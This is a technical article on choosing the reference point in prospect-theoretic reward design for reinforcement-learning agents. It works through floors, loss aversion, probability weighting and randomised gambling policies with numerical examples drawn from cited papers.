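# Choosing the reference point in reward design so that an agent does not gamble to escape losses

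## What is a reference point, and why does an agent gamble below it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The task's designer assigns a number, the reward, to each step, and the sum of the rewards over one episode (one run of the task from start to finish) is the return. The standard agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, aiming for the highest average return. It is therefore indifferent to risk. For example, it values a sure return of 2 the same as an even chance of 4 or nothing, because both average 2.

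In *Prospect Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) proposed a model of how people choose under risk. In this model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral. They value these gains and losses along a curve that bends one way for gains and the other way for losses, and is steeper for losses.

Some reinforcement-learning researchers now build this model into the objective that an agent maximises, usually because the agent will act for people whose feelings about risk matter. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) gives portfolio management and the treatment of chronic pain as examples. When such an agent expects to end below its reference point, it will often do as people do and take a gamble that is worse on average than the safe option.

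### The value function

The ordinary agent maximises the average of the return x. The prospect-theoretic agent first passes x through a value function v, which measures how far x lies from the reference point x0. Kahneman and Tversky's formula is

v(x) = (x − x0)^α  if x ≥ x0

v(x) = −λ(x0 − x)^α  if x < x0

Lepel and Barakat give α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 as the commonly used parameters. The exponent α sets how strongly the curve bends. With these values and x0 = 0, a gain of 10 has a felt value of about 7.6 and a gain of 20 about 14.0, less than twice as much. The factor λ represents loss aversion by making a loss weigh 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size, so a loss of 10 has a felt value of about −17.1.

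If α and λ both equal 1, v(x) is simply x − x0. The reference point shifts the value of every option by the same amount, so it cannot change any choice. It affects choices only through the curve's bend on either side of x0 and its kink at x0.

Lepel and Barakat show the effect of the bend with two small bandit problems. A bandit here is a task with a single choice among several "arms", each with its own odds. In their gain bandit, one arm pays a sure 2 and the other pays 5 or 0 with equal probability. The loss bandit flips the signs, so one arm pays a sure −2 and the other pays −5 or 0 with equal probability. They set α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and x0 = 0.

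Suppose the agent in the loss bandit weights outcomes by their actual probabilities. The sure arm then has a felt value of −2.5 × 2^0.6, or about −3.79, and the gamble has a felt value of half of −2.5 × 5^0.6, or about −3.28. The agent therefore takes the gamble, although the gamble's average return is −2.5 and the sure arm's is −2.

The agent gambles because the first units of a loss hurt it more than later ones. Recovering from a loss of 2 to zero raises its felt value by 3.79, while slipping from a loss of 2 to a loss of 5 lowers it by only 2.78. The possible recovery therefore outweighs the possible slip, even though the slip is larger in reward (3 versus 2).

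### Why the curve makes the agent seek or avoid risk

Jensen's inequality generalizes this. If a function f is concave (it flattens as x rises, as v does above x0), the average of f over a gamble is at most f at the gamble's average. If f is convex (it steepens as x rises, as v does below x0), the average of f is at least that value. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) applies the inequality to a choice between a gamble and a sure outcome equal to its mean, where all the gamble's outcomes lie on the same side of the reference point. The agent prefers the sure outcome in the gain region and the gamble in the loss region.

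That comparison holds the average fixed, but the loss bandit does not. When the sure loss equals the gamble's average of −2.5, Jensen's inequality implies that the agent prefers the gamble, which feels like −3.28, to the sure loss, which feels like −4.33. How much average return the agent will give up to gamble depends on the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that feels exactly as good as the gamble. Here it is about −1.57. The agent will therefore gamble rather than accept any sure loss bigger than about 1.57, giving up to about 0.93 of expected return.

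Loss aversion does not affect the choice in the loss bandit. Both arms lie at or below x0, so λ multiplies both felt values and drops out of the comparison. Loss aversion matters when a gamble can end on either side of the reference point. An even chance of winning or losing the same amount d has a felt value of d^α(1 − λ)/2, which is negative whenever λ exceeds 1, so an agent at its reference point turns the bet down.

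Loss aversion gives less protection when the bet is lopsided. A companion paper, *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026), examines a stricter condition under which an agent rejects every fair two-outcome bet around x0, including bets with a small likely gain and a large unlikely loss. It finds that this condition can conflict with a loss curve that flattens out, as the power curve used here does. For example, a bet that wins 1 with probability 100/101 and loses 100 otherwise is fair, but with α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5 its felt value is about +0.60, so the loss-averse agent accepts it. For these parameters, a fair bet becomes attractive once the possible loss is about ten times the possible gain. With α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, the ratio would have to be several hundred.

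### Probability weighting and the CPT value

Prospect theory has one more component, and it can strengthen or cancel the effects of the curve. People do not take probabilities at face value. As *Prospect Theory* puts it in its abstract, they underweight outcomes that are "merely probable" beside outcomes that are certain, and they overweight very small probabilities. A weighting function w describes the distortion. A common form is

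w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

with η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.6, a probability of 0.01 counts as about 0.058, a probability of 0.5 as about 0.42 and a probability of 0.99 as about 0.91.

The 1979 theory distorted the probability of each outcome separately, which could lead it to rank a gamble above another that was plainly better. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, repaired this by distorting cumulative probabilities, and the result is cumulative prospect theory, or CPT. One ranks the outcomes from the worst loss, x₋ₘ, through the neutral outcome x0 to the best gain, xₙ, with probabilities p₋ₘ to pₙ. The CPT value is then the sum of felt values, each multiplied by a decision weight:

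CPT value = Σ πᵢ v(xᵢ)

for a gain, πᵢ = w⁺(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w⁺(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ)

for a loss, πᵢ = w⁻(p₋ₘ + … + pᵢ) − w⁻(p₋ₘ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

The weight on a gain is the distorted probability of doing at least that well, minus the distorted probability of doing strictly better. The weight on a loss is the distorted probability of doing at least that badly, minus the distorted probability of doing strictly worse. Gains and losses may have different weighting functions, which is why w is marked with a sign.

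Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the sum with a die. The player receives the number shown if it is even and pays it if it is odd. The gain of 6 gets the weight w⁺(1/6), the gain of 4 gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and the gain of 2 gets w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). The losses of 5, 3 and 1 get their weights in the same way, starting from the worst. Without distortion, every weight is 1/6. The game pays +0.5 on average, but with these undistorted weights its felt value for an agent with α = 0.6 and λ = 2.5 is about −1.19, so the agent refuses to play.

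Probability weighting adds to the curve's effect when the agent faces an even chance of a larger loss, because w shrinks the one-half and makes the gamble more attractive. It has the opposite effect when the gamble carries a small chance of disaster, because w inflates that chance. With η = 0.6, the value of the last section's bet, a likely 1 against an unlikely −100, drops from +0.60 to about −1.36, and the agent declines it. Tversky and Kahneman found a corresponding pattern in experiments with people, who tended to seek risk when a loss was probable and avoid it when a loss was improbable. Risk-seeking below the reference point is therefore a tendency, and it is strongest when the odds of losing are substantial.

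### What the trained agents did

Lepel and Barakat trained three kinds of agent on both bandits, with five independent runs of each. All three learned by policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions to raise the objective, and differed only in that objective. The first maximised the average return. The second maximised the average of an exponential utility, (1 − e^(−0.5x))/0.5, which is concave everywhere and is a standard way to make an agent cautious. The third maximised the CPT value, with the parameters given above and a weighting function that underweights a probability of one-half.

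| Objective | Arm chosen in the gain bandit | Arm chosen in the loss bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | Gamble (mean 2.5) | Sure −2 |
| Exponential utility | Sure 2 | Sure −2 |
| CPT value | Sure 2 | Gamble (mean −2.5) |

With the same parameters, the CPT agent gave up average return to avoid risk in one bandit and to take risk in the other. Neither of the other objectives produced this reversal, which psychologists call the reflection effect.

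The experiment is modest evidence, because anyone can compute the best arm for each objective in a few lines, so the result mainly shows that the training method finds it. The agent's choice also depends on the parameters. With the commonly used α = 0.88 and no probability weighting, the certainty equivalent of the gamble in the loss bandit is about −2.27, so the agent prefers the sure −2. It prefers the gamble only when α falls below about 0.76, or when w reduces the weight of the one-half probability below about 0.45. The weighting function above does this at η = 0.6, giving the gamble a value of −3.85 against −4.14 for the sure loss. A convex loss region therefore makes the agent give up some average return to gamble, but only up to a limit that depends on how sharply the curve bends and how far w distorts the odds.

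### Gambling for resurrection

In a task with many steps, the same arithmetic applies to the total reward, including what the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent with the bandit parameters has collected −2 by the last step, and can either stop there or take an even chance of +2 or −3. Stopping leaves it with a total of −2, and gambling leaves it with 0 or −5 with equal odds. These are the same options as in the loss bandit, so it gambles. An agent that had collected +10 would choose between a sure 10 and an even chance of 12 or 7, and would decline the gamble. An ordinary return-maximiser would decline in both cases, because the gamble loses 0.5 on average regardless of earlier rewards.

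Economists call the first agent's behavior gambling for resurrection, a term they use for a nearly bankrupt firm that bets what it has left on a long shot because only a win can save it. The gamble's appeal depends on whether it can bring the agent back to its reference point, or at least near it, because the curve is steepest just below x0 and almost straight far from it. An agent that is far behind therefore tends to decline small bad bets and accept large ones. At −100, the same agent declines the same gamble of +2 or −3 because the curve hardly bends over so short a stretch, but it accepts an even chance of +100 or −150, which loses 25 on average.

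Because of this dependence on the past, a policy based only on the current state cannot distinguish being behind from being ahead. Lepel and Barakat prove that an agent can choose well under a CPT objective without its whole history, using only the current state, the time step and the reward collected so far. Giving the agent this reward total may improve its performance on the objective, but it also gives the agent the information it needs to gamble when it is behind.

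### Who sets the reference point

Lepel and Barakat set x0 = 0 in the bandits. They assume that the designer knows the value function and the weighting function, from experts, surveys or behavioural studies, and supplies both to the training algorithm. Such a reference point is *written in*, so the designer can read it, change it and train again.

People acquire their reference points without anyone specifying them. Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into a framing phase, in which the decision maker constructs a picture of the options and their outcomes, and a valuation phase, in which the decision maker applies the value function to that picture. Describing the same problem in terms of gains or in terms of losses can produce opposite choices, and Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1992 that no formal theory of framing was available. Vaidanis and Kountouris note that the neutral point may be,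 for example, the status quo, an outcome already obtained, an expected outcome or a satisfactory level, and that it may vary with the individual and the context. An artificial agent could also acquire a reference point if its training gave it a sense of normal return that nobody had specified.

A designer can estimate a person's acquired reference point and write it into the agent. Lepel and Barakat note that in applications involving people, the reference point typically comes from data and is tuned to the person. In their pain-management example, a fall in pain from level 7 to level 5 means something different to a patient whose baseline is 5 than to one whose baseline is 3. They expect the resulting policy to prescribe opioids when pain is well above the patient's baseline, accepting the risk of dependency for the chance of relief, and to move away from opioids as that risk grows. This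 is a thought experiment, but it shows why the location of x0 may affect what the agent does as well as how outcomes are scored.

A designer who wants a prospect-theoretic agent that doesn't gamble therefore has to decide where to put the reference point x0 among the returns the agent can obtain, since moving it changes what the agent chooses. If the point is written in, the designer picks a number or a rule, and needs to know the drawbacks of that choice in the gain region, where the agent is cautious. If the agent acquires the point, the designer controls only the rewards and experience from which the agent learns what is normal, and also has to ask whether the point will stay where those rewards first put it.

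## Can a fixed floor keep every outcome in the gain region?

A designer who hard-codes the reference point x0 can keep every return in the gain region by finding a floor, a level below which no return can fall whatever the agent does, and setting x0 at or below it. The agent then never reaches the convex loss region that made it gamble in the loss bandit.

### The result and its proof

Let R be the return that a policy produces, and suppose that R ≥ x0 with certainty for every policy the agent could follow. Suppose also that the agent takes probabilities at face value. As Lepel and Barakat note, the CPT value without probability weighting is the average felt value of the gains minus the average felt size of the losses. No return falls below x0, so the losses contribute nothing and the agent maximises

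E[(R − x0)^α]

where E stands for the average over the possible returns. The factor λ has disappeared, and for α below 1 the curve (x − x0)^α is concave everywhere the agent can go. The agent is now an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility.

By Jensen's inequality, such an agent never prefers a gamble to a sure payoff equal to the gamble's mean. To prove the inequality, take a gamble X whose outcomes are all at least x0, with mean m. If m equals x0, the gamble always pays x0 and is not really a gamble. If m is greater than x0, draw the tangent to v at m. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so every outcome x satisfies

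v(x) ≤ v(m) + v′(m)(x − m)

Averaging both sides over the outcomes of X gives E[v(X)] ≤ v(m), since the last term vanishes because the average of x − m is zero. When α is below 1, the curve touches the tangent only at m, so the agent strictly prefers the sure payoff.

Because v rises with x, the agent also prefers any sure payoff larger than m to the gamble. Unlike the agent in the loss bandit, it therefore never gives up average return to gamble. It may still choose a gamble over a sure payoff if the gamble's average is sufficiently higher.

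The result also holds partway through an episode because the value function takes the total return as its input. Even after large losses, every total the agent can reach is at or above x0.

With x0 = 0, the agent accepted the lopsided fair bet from the previous section, a likely 1 against an unlikely −100. With x0 = −100 and the same α of 0.6, it refuses the bet, because refusing has a felt value of 100^0.6, or about 15.85, and accepting has a felt value of about 15.79.

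The proof requires undistorted probabilities. Under decision weights, the average of x − m does not generally equal zero, so an agent with probability weighting can still favor long shots above the floor.

### Moving the reference point through the loss bandit

The floor is −5, the lowest possible return in the loss bandit. The table shows the felt value of each arm as x0 moves from 0 down to the floor, with α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and no probability weighting.

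| Reference point x0 | Sure −2 | −5 or 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.79 | −3.28 | Gamble |
| −0.5 | −3.19 | −2.75 | Gamble |
| −1 | −2.50 | −2.37 | Gamble |
| −1.15 | −2.27 | −2.26 | Almost indifferent |
| −1.5 | −1.65 | −2.01 | Sure −2 |
| −2 | 0 | −1.66 | Sure −2 |
| −5 | 1.93 | 1.31 | Sure −2 |

With the reference point at the floor, the gamble's certainty equivalent is about −3.43. The agent would therefore give up about 0.93 of average return to avoid gambling, as much as it would give up to gamble when x0 = 0.

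The choice flips when x0 is near −1.15, well above the floor, while the sure −2 still counts as a loss. There, a recovery from −2 to 0 raises the felt value by 3.36, and a slip from −2 to −5 lowers it by 3.35. The flip comes this early largely because of loss aversion. With x0 = 0, the recovery and the slip both lay in the loss region, so λ did not affect the comparison. Once x0 is below zero, the part of the recovery above x0 is a gain, which λ does not magnify, while the whole slip is still a loss. With λ = 1, the flip would come only at about −1.90.

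The flip point also depends on the other parameters. With a probability weighting of η = 0.6, it moves down to about −1.48. With the same weighting and the commonly used values α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, it is about −0.41.

A designer who knew that the agent would face only this bandit could therefore stop at x0 = −1.2. But with that reference point, the agent would still gamble if offered a sure −3.2 against an even chance of −6.2 or −1.2, because this is the original loss bandit moved down by 1.2. A floor applies to every choice in the task, including those the designer has not listed.

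### Computing a floor

The simplest floor comes from the largest penalty P that a single step can bring. Over a horizon of H steps, the agent cannot lose more than P on each, so the return is at least −H × P. If the return discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the penalties add up to at most

P + γP + γ²P + … = P/(1 − γ)

and −P/(1 − γ) is a floor however long the episode lasts. With P = 1 and γ = 0.99 this gives −100. If the episode also ends after H steps, the sum stops early and the floor rises to −P(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), which is about −63 for H = 100.

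The floor must be computed for the same return that the value function receives. An undiscounted episode of 500 steps with P = 1 can have a return as low as −500, so a reference point of −100, computed from γ = 0.99, would leave returns between −500 and −100 in the loss region.

Lepel and Barakat assume that every reward lies between −r_max and r_max and that the horizon H is finite, so −H × r_max is always a floor on the return. They conjecture that their training method extends to discounted returns without a horizon, but they have not proved it. A designer can already compute the discounted floor by hand, but does not yet have the same guarantee for training an agent on it.

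The bound −H × P can be far too low because it assumes the worst penalty at every step. For example, suppose a task has 100 steps, and each step gives a reward of −0.1 unless the agent crashes, which gives −10 and ends the episode. The bound is −1,000, but the worst possible return is −19.9, from 99 ordinary steps followed by a crash.

A designer who has a full model of the task can find the exact worst case by working backwards from the end. Let W_t(s) be the lowest return the agent can collect from step t onward when it is in state s, with W_H = 0 at the end of the episode. Then

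W_t(s) = min over a and s′ of [ r(s, a) + W_{t+1}(s′) ]

where a ranges over the available actions and s′ over the states to which a can lead. The value at the starting state is the highest floor that is still safe. This calculation needs the rewards and transitions in advance, whereas Lepel and Barakat's algorithm treats both as unknown and learns from sampled episodes. A designer in their setting would usually have to fall back on r_max.

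### What a loose floor costs

A floor that is much too low still prevents the agent from paying to gamble, but it also removes most of the caution that the value function was supposed to supply. The standard measure of caution is absolute risk aversion, A(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x), which compares how fast the curve bends with how steep it is. Above the floor, v′(x) = α(x − x0)^(α−1) and v″(x) = −α(1 − α)(x − x0)^(α−2), so

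A(x) = (1 − α)/(x − x0)

Caution therefore decreases in proportion to the distance from the reference point. Vaidanis and Kountouris give the Arrow-Pratt approximation, which converts A into an amount of reward. To avoid a small gamble, an agent will give up an average return of about half of A times the gamble's variance.

With the floor at −100, as in the example with P = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent is almost risk-neutral. At a return of 0 and with α = 0.6, its absolute risk aversion is 0.4/100, or 0.004. It would give up about 0.002 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 1, compared with about 0.04 if the floor were −5. In the loss bandit, the amount it would give up to avoid the gamble falls from 0.93 at x0 = −5 to about 0.013 at x0 = −100.

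The loss of caution matters even at moderate distances. In the gain bandit, the agent took the sure 2 over the gamble when x0 was 0. As x0 falls it switches to the gamble at about −0.60, before it stops gambling in the loss bandit at −1.15. Without probability weighting, then, no reference point at or below zero makes this agent choose the safe arm in both bandits. Below −1.15 it picks the same arms as an agent that simply maximises average return. (A weighting function with η = 0.6 keeps it cautious in both at x0 = −5, because it marks down the even chance of the better outcome.)

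How much this matters depends on why the designer chose prospect theory. If the only aim is to stop the agent from accepting a lower expected reward in order to gamble, a loose floor achieves that. If the agent is supposed to reproduce a person's caution about gains and dislike of losses, a loose floor removes the caution, and any floor removes the dislike of losses because λ no longer has any effect.

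A designer who wants steady caution can instead use constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), an exponential utility for which A is the same at every return. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained language models toward a CARA utility with A = 0.01 per dollar. They chose CARA partly because a CARA agent's choices do not depend on its current resources or on what it expects to receive later, which makes the right choice easy to reward. An agent with α = 0.6 above a floor has A = 0.01 only when its return is 40 above x0, and it is more cautious below that level and bolder above it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* also recommends CARA, as a way to make an AI system with the wrong goals willing to accept a modest payment for cooperating.

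The exponential curve also simplifies the policy. Lepel and Barakat cite a result by Bäuerle and Rieder that, without probability weighting, an agent can always ignore its accumulated reward only if its utility is a straight line or an exponential. The power curve above a floor is neither, so the agent still has to track that reward.

A designer cannot decide how low to set the reference point x0 by comparing CPT values. In a Bitcoin trading test, Lepel and Barakat found that smaller reference points gave larger CPT values. Lowering x0 raises the value CPT assigns to every return, so the overall CPT value rises even if the agent's behaviour does not change.

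### Where the floor fails

Some weaknesses of the floor are deduced from its definition rather than from experiments. They involve unbounded penalties, outcomes the designer did not foresee, and learned rewards.

If penalties have no limit, no floor exists. This happens when a cost grows with the square of a robot's distance from its target, or when a reward has Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. An undiscounted episode that can go on forever has the same problem, even when each penalty is small. Lepel and Barakat's assumptions exclude all these cases. With Gaussian noise, the designer can still make losses rare. If the noise over a whole episode has a standard deviation of 10, a reference point 30 below the average return leaves about one chance in 740 of ending in the loss region. An agent heading for that region still has a reason to gamble. The designer could instead clip the payoffs at some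 level, which creates a floor but also changes the agent's incentives.

An unforeseen outcome can be worse, because it restores the gambling in full. Suppose a designer sets x0 = −5 after listing every known penalty, and a fault nobody considered leaves the agent choosing between a sure −7 and an even chance of −10 or −5. This is the loss bandit moved down by 5, and the agent gambles even though the gamble averages −7.5. The designer can add a safety margin by putting x0 below the worst known outcome, but this reduces curvature, as described above. Lowering x0 from −5 to −25 cuts absolute risk aversion at a return of 0 from 0.08 to 0.016.

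The same problem arises when the reward comes from a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would rate an action. Even if all the ratings in its training data lie between −1 and 1, ordinary training does not prevent the network from producing −3 on an input unlike any it has seen. In a 100-step task, 100 such outputs would total −300, well below the floor of −100 that a designer might infer from the ratings. The agent's learning can lead it into unfamiliar situations, so the designer cannot assume that such inputs will stay rare. Restricting the network's output to between −1 and 1 makes −100 a true floor, provided the designer adds no further penalties afterward.

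### Gambles that a floor leaves in place

Even a correct floor stops only the gambles that lower average return. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied a risk-neutral agent that has no reference point but appears to gamble for resurrection. The agent's state is a number S, and the task ends in catastrophe when S reaches zero. In one version, a safe action lowers S by 16, and a risky action raises it by 30 with probability 0.4 and lowers it by 50 otherwise. The reward is the change in S, the penalty for a catastrophe is 100,000, and the discount factor is 0.95.

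Over a single step, the safe action is better because it loses 16, while the risky one loses 18 on average. But Chen's agent takes the risky action in the 16 states nearest the catastrophe, where the safe action leads to catastrophe on the next step. Winning the gamble only postpones the catastrophe, but discounting reduces the penalty for a later one. Chen solved 69 environments in which every action loses on average, and in all of them the agent gambled in the states nearest the catastrophe.

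Placing x0 at the floor would not change this behaviour. With S = 10, the safe action gives a return of about −95,016. The risky action gives −95,050 if it fails, which is the lowest return from this state, and about −81,464 if it succeeds and the agent plays safe afterwards. With x0 at −95,050 and α at 0.6, the felt value is about 8 for the safe action and about 121 for the gamble. The agent gambles because the gamble has the better average return, about −89,600, and the proof above allows such choices. This result is a deduction from Chen's parameters, as Chen did not test a prospect-theoretic agent. A designer who wants to stop these gambles has to change the environment or the penalties, since the reference point does not cause them.

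### Agents that do not adopt the designer's reference point

The floor result assumes that the designer has specified the reference point. People, and agents that learned their attitudes to risk from data, may use a different one.

*Searching for the reference point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) found that people in an experiment with payoffs of up to a week's salary most often used the status quo or a security level as their reference point. The security level is the highest of the options' minimum outcomes. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) reanalysed these data, which cover 139 people making 70 choices each. A model that picked the best of six possible reference points for each person failed a statistical test for only 1.4% of them, compared with 14% for standard cumulative prospect theory. The first model is more flexible, so it can fit choices more easily, but the difference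 suggests that reference points vary from person to person.

The two common reference points, the status quo and the security level, produce different behaviour, and neither can replace a floor. In the loss bandit, the status quo is 0, and a person with the bandit parameters gambles. The security level is −2, the worst outcome of the sure arm, and with that reference point the same person refuses the gamble. But in the bet that wins 1 or loses 100, the security level is 0, the payoff from refusing, so this person accepts the bet that an agent with its reference point at the floor of −100 refused. An agent trained to imitate human choices could learn to use either reference point.

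Language models have their own attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, which is cautious, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is exactly risk-neutral on their scale. They attribute the change to newer models computing the average payoff more often. Stating a reference point in the instructions would not affect a model that chooses this way, because x0 shifts every option equally when the value function is a straight line.

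Not every new model behaves like this. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven choices together or one at a time. The same change made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. The main test offered only gains and stated no reference point, so it cannot show what any of these models would do below a reference point.

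Wording may also set a reference point that the designer did not intend. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models changed their choices between gain and loss descriptions about as much as people do, and models trained to follow instructions sometimes did so more. But this evidence is second-hand and covers older models, and several newer models make steady choices when the wording changes. Mikaelson and colleagues still expect gain and loss framing to matter and call for a fuller test.

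Training can change a model's attitude to risk, but not reliably. Dhoot and colleagues wrote the CARA utility as a list of first-person character statements and trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had the list in their instructions. The two Gemma models nearly matched their instructed copies on the main benchmark, but the two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on test items near the point of indifference. Dhoot and colleagues did not train a reference point, but a designer who tried to could expect similarly uneven results.

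A designer can use the loss bandit to check where such an agent's reference point ended up, by adding the same amount c to all three payoffs and recording which values of c make the agent gamble. With α = 0.6, λ = 2.5 and no probability weighting, an agent with reference point x0 gambles only when c is between about x0 − 0.60 and x0 + 1.15. An agent that has adopted a floor of −5 therefore gambles when c is between about −5.60 and −3.85, and one that still uses zero gambles when c is between about −0.60 and 1.15. The designer needs estimates of α and λ to locate the reference point precisely, but a gamble at c = 0 would be enough to show that the agent is not using the floor.

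## What risk-taking remains when every outcome counts as a gain?

The floor result assumed that the agent weights outcomes by their true probabilities, and it ruled out only gambles that lower average return. An agent that distorts probabilities will give up average return for a small chance of a large reward, even when every outcome is above its floor. In some environments, gambling gives a higher average return, so even an agent with no reference point will gamble.

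### Long shots under probability weighting

Suppose an agent can take a sure 1 or a 1% chance of 30, with nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 0.3. Let x0 = 0, so that no outcome is a loss, and let α = 0.88 and η = 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains. The prize is worth 30^0.88, or about 19.95, to the agent. With undistorted probabilities, the gamble is worth about 0.20 and the agent declines it. Under the weighting function, a probability of 1% counts as about 5.5%, which raises the gamble's value to about 1.10. This exceeds the sure payoff's value of 1, so the agent gambles and gives up 0.7 of average return.

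*Generalized Lottery Trees* (2018), which designs lottery-based rewards for crowdsourcing, lists the same tendency in people as part of a fourfold pattern: they avoid risk over likely gains and unlikely losses, and seek it over likely losses and unlikely gains. Only the risk-seeking over likely losses comes from the convex loss region, so lowering x0 removes only that part.

Lowering x0 actually makes the long shot more attractive. With the reference point at −d, the agent gambles when

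w(0.01) > [(1 + d)^α − d^α] / [(30 + d)^α − d^α]

The right-hand side is the lowest weight on winning that would make the gamble worthwhile. Vaidanis and Kountouris use this kind of threshold to separate the two parts of the theory, since the curve alone sets the threshold and the weighting function determines whether the weight on winning reaches it. For a straight line the threshold would be 1/30, or 3.3%, and they prove that a concave curve always raises it. With α = 0.88 it is 5.0% at x0 = 0 and 3.4% at x0 = −100. As the floor drops, the curve gets closer to a straight line and discourages the gamble less, but w(0.01) stays at 5.5%, above both thresholds.

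The table gives the gamble's certainty equivalent for these parameters and for the α = 0.6 and η = 0.6 of the earlier examples.

| Reference point x0 | α = 0.88, η = 0.61 | α = 0.6, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| −5 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| −30 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| −100 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Far below every outcome | 1.66 | 1.73 |

The agent in the last column declines the gamble at x0 = 0 and accepts it once x0 is below about −3.25. The floor of −5 that stopped it from gambling in the loss bandit therefore makes it gamble here.

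Setting the reference point x0 at the worst outcome also removes loss aversion, which makes some long shots more attractive. *Optimal design of lottery with cumulative prospect theory* (2022) describes a lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.5%, pays 0.1 with probability 9.5% and loses 0.1 otherwise. Its average is −0.0305, yet it can attract a CPT agent. With α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and η = 0.61 for gains and losses alike, an agent with x0 = 0 values a ticket the same as a sure payoff of about 0.07. If x0 moves down to −0.1, the equivalent sure payoff rises to about 0.175, because the 90% chance of losing 0.1 no longer counts as a loss.

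The rarer the prize, the larger the factor by which the agent overweights its probability. At η = 0.61, a chance of one in a thousand is weighted at about 14 times its true value, and a chance of one in a million at about 219 times. But the difference w(p) − p never exceeds about 0.087, so above the floor the agent gives up at most about 8.7% of the gap between a gamble's best and worst outcomes. Capping the largest reward therefore limits this sacrifice, but lowering the reference point does not.

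Lepel and Barakat trained agents to cross a five-by-five grid, with a reward of 10 for each safe step and 50,000 at the goal. One cell gives a reward of one million with probability 1% and −1,000 otherwise. The CPT agent learned to step into that cell from the one above it with high probability, while an agent trained on an exponential utility without probability weighting took less risk there. Lepel and Barakat attribute the difference partly to the CPT agent overweighting the 1% chance. The size of that effect can't be determined from the comparison because the two agents also had different utility curves. Entering the cell did not reduce the CPT agent's average return, since the cell's average reward is about 9,010.

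### Policies that gamble at random

Probability weighting can also make it best for an agent to gamble only some of the time. Lepel and Barakat prove this with a small example. Action A pays a sure 1, and action B pays 1.5 or nothing with equal probability, an average of 0.75. The value function is a straight line, there are no losses, and the weighting function stresses the best 10% of outcomes:

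w(x) = 5x  if x ≤ 0.1

w(x) = 0.5 + (5/9)(x − 0.1)  otherwise

Let q be the probability that the agent chooses B. It receives at least 1 with probability 1 − q/2 and receives 1.5 with probability q/2, so

CPT value = w(1 − q/2) + 0.5 w(q/2)

Always choosing A gives 1, always choosing B gives 13/12 (about 1.08), and choosing B one time in five gives 43/36 (about 1.19), the best available. At q = 0.2, the prize of 1.5 arrives exactly 10% of the time, which is where the steep part of w ends. Gambling more often adds prizes that get only a small weight, while zeros replace more of the sure payoffs. The average return at the optimum is 0.95, which is 0.05 less than always choosing A.

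Lowering the reference point does not change this result because the value function is a straight line. Adding curvature does not remove the gamble either. With α = 0.6 and x0 = 0, the best q is still 0.2.

Lepel and Barakat also trained agents on this problem, running their algorithm 100 times for each of several batch sizes (the number of episodes sampled per update). The agents approached the target, a probability of 0.8 for the sure action. With small batches they fell short of it, so they gambled more than was optimal under their objective. The error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. Lepel and Barakat suspect that the steep weight on the top 10% makes sampling errors in one direction matter more than errors in the other. If so, other weighting functions could produce an error in the opposite direction.

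An agent may need to randomise even when the function has no sharp corner. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a 1% chance of 30, with x0 = 0 and the standard weights, always gambling is worth 1.10, but gambling 80% of the time is worth about 1.19. Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study tasks without a time limit in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*. In their main setting, the agent moves between states until it reaches one of several end states, each with its own reward. They prove that an optimal policy may have to randomise, but never needs to remember anything beyond the current state. Lepel and Barakat's agents also needed the reward total because rewards accumulated along the way, whereas here the only reward comes at the end.

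A randomised policy makes gambling harder to rule out, because the agent may choose the safe action in most test episodes and still be following a policy that deliberately gambles. Testers would have to estimate how often it gambles, which takes many episodes if the rate is one in five and far more if it is one in a thousand.

### Changing the weights

The simplest remedy is to set the weights to the identity, w(p) = p. The floor result then applies in full, and the agent declines the 1% chance of 30. Lepel and Barakat cite Bäuerle and Rieder's result that, with identity weights, some deterministic policy is always optimal, provided that it can depend on the state, the time step and the reward total. Training is also easier because their algorithm needs only the felt value of each return. With other weights, it has to estimate the distribution of returns from a sorted sample of episodes to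 work out how heavily to weight each one.

The drawback of identity weights is that the agent no longer treats rare events as people do. In Lepel and Barakat's pain-management example, overweighting a rare catastrophe moves the policy away from opioids as the risk of dependency grows. Identity weights remove that reason for caution along with the preference for long shots. They also make the agent switch to the gamble in the gain bandit at x0 = −5, although it still takes the sure −2 in the loss bandit.

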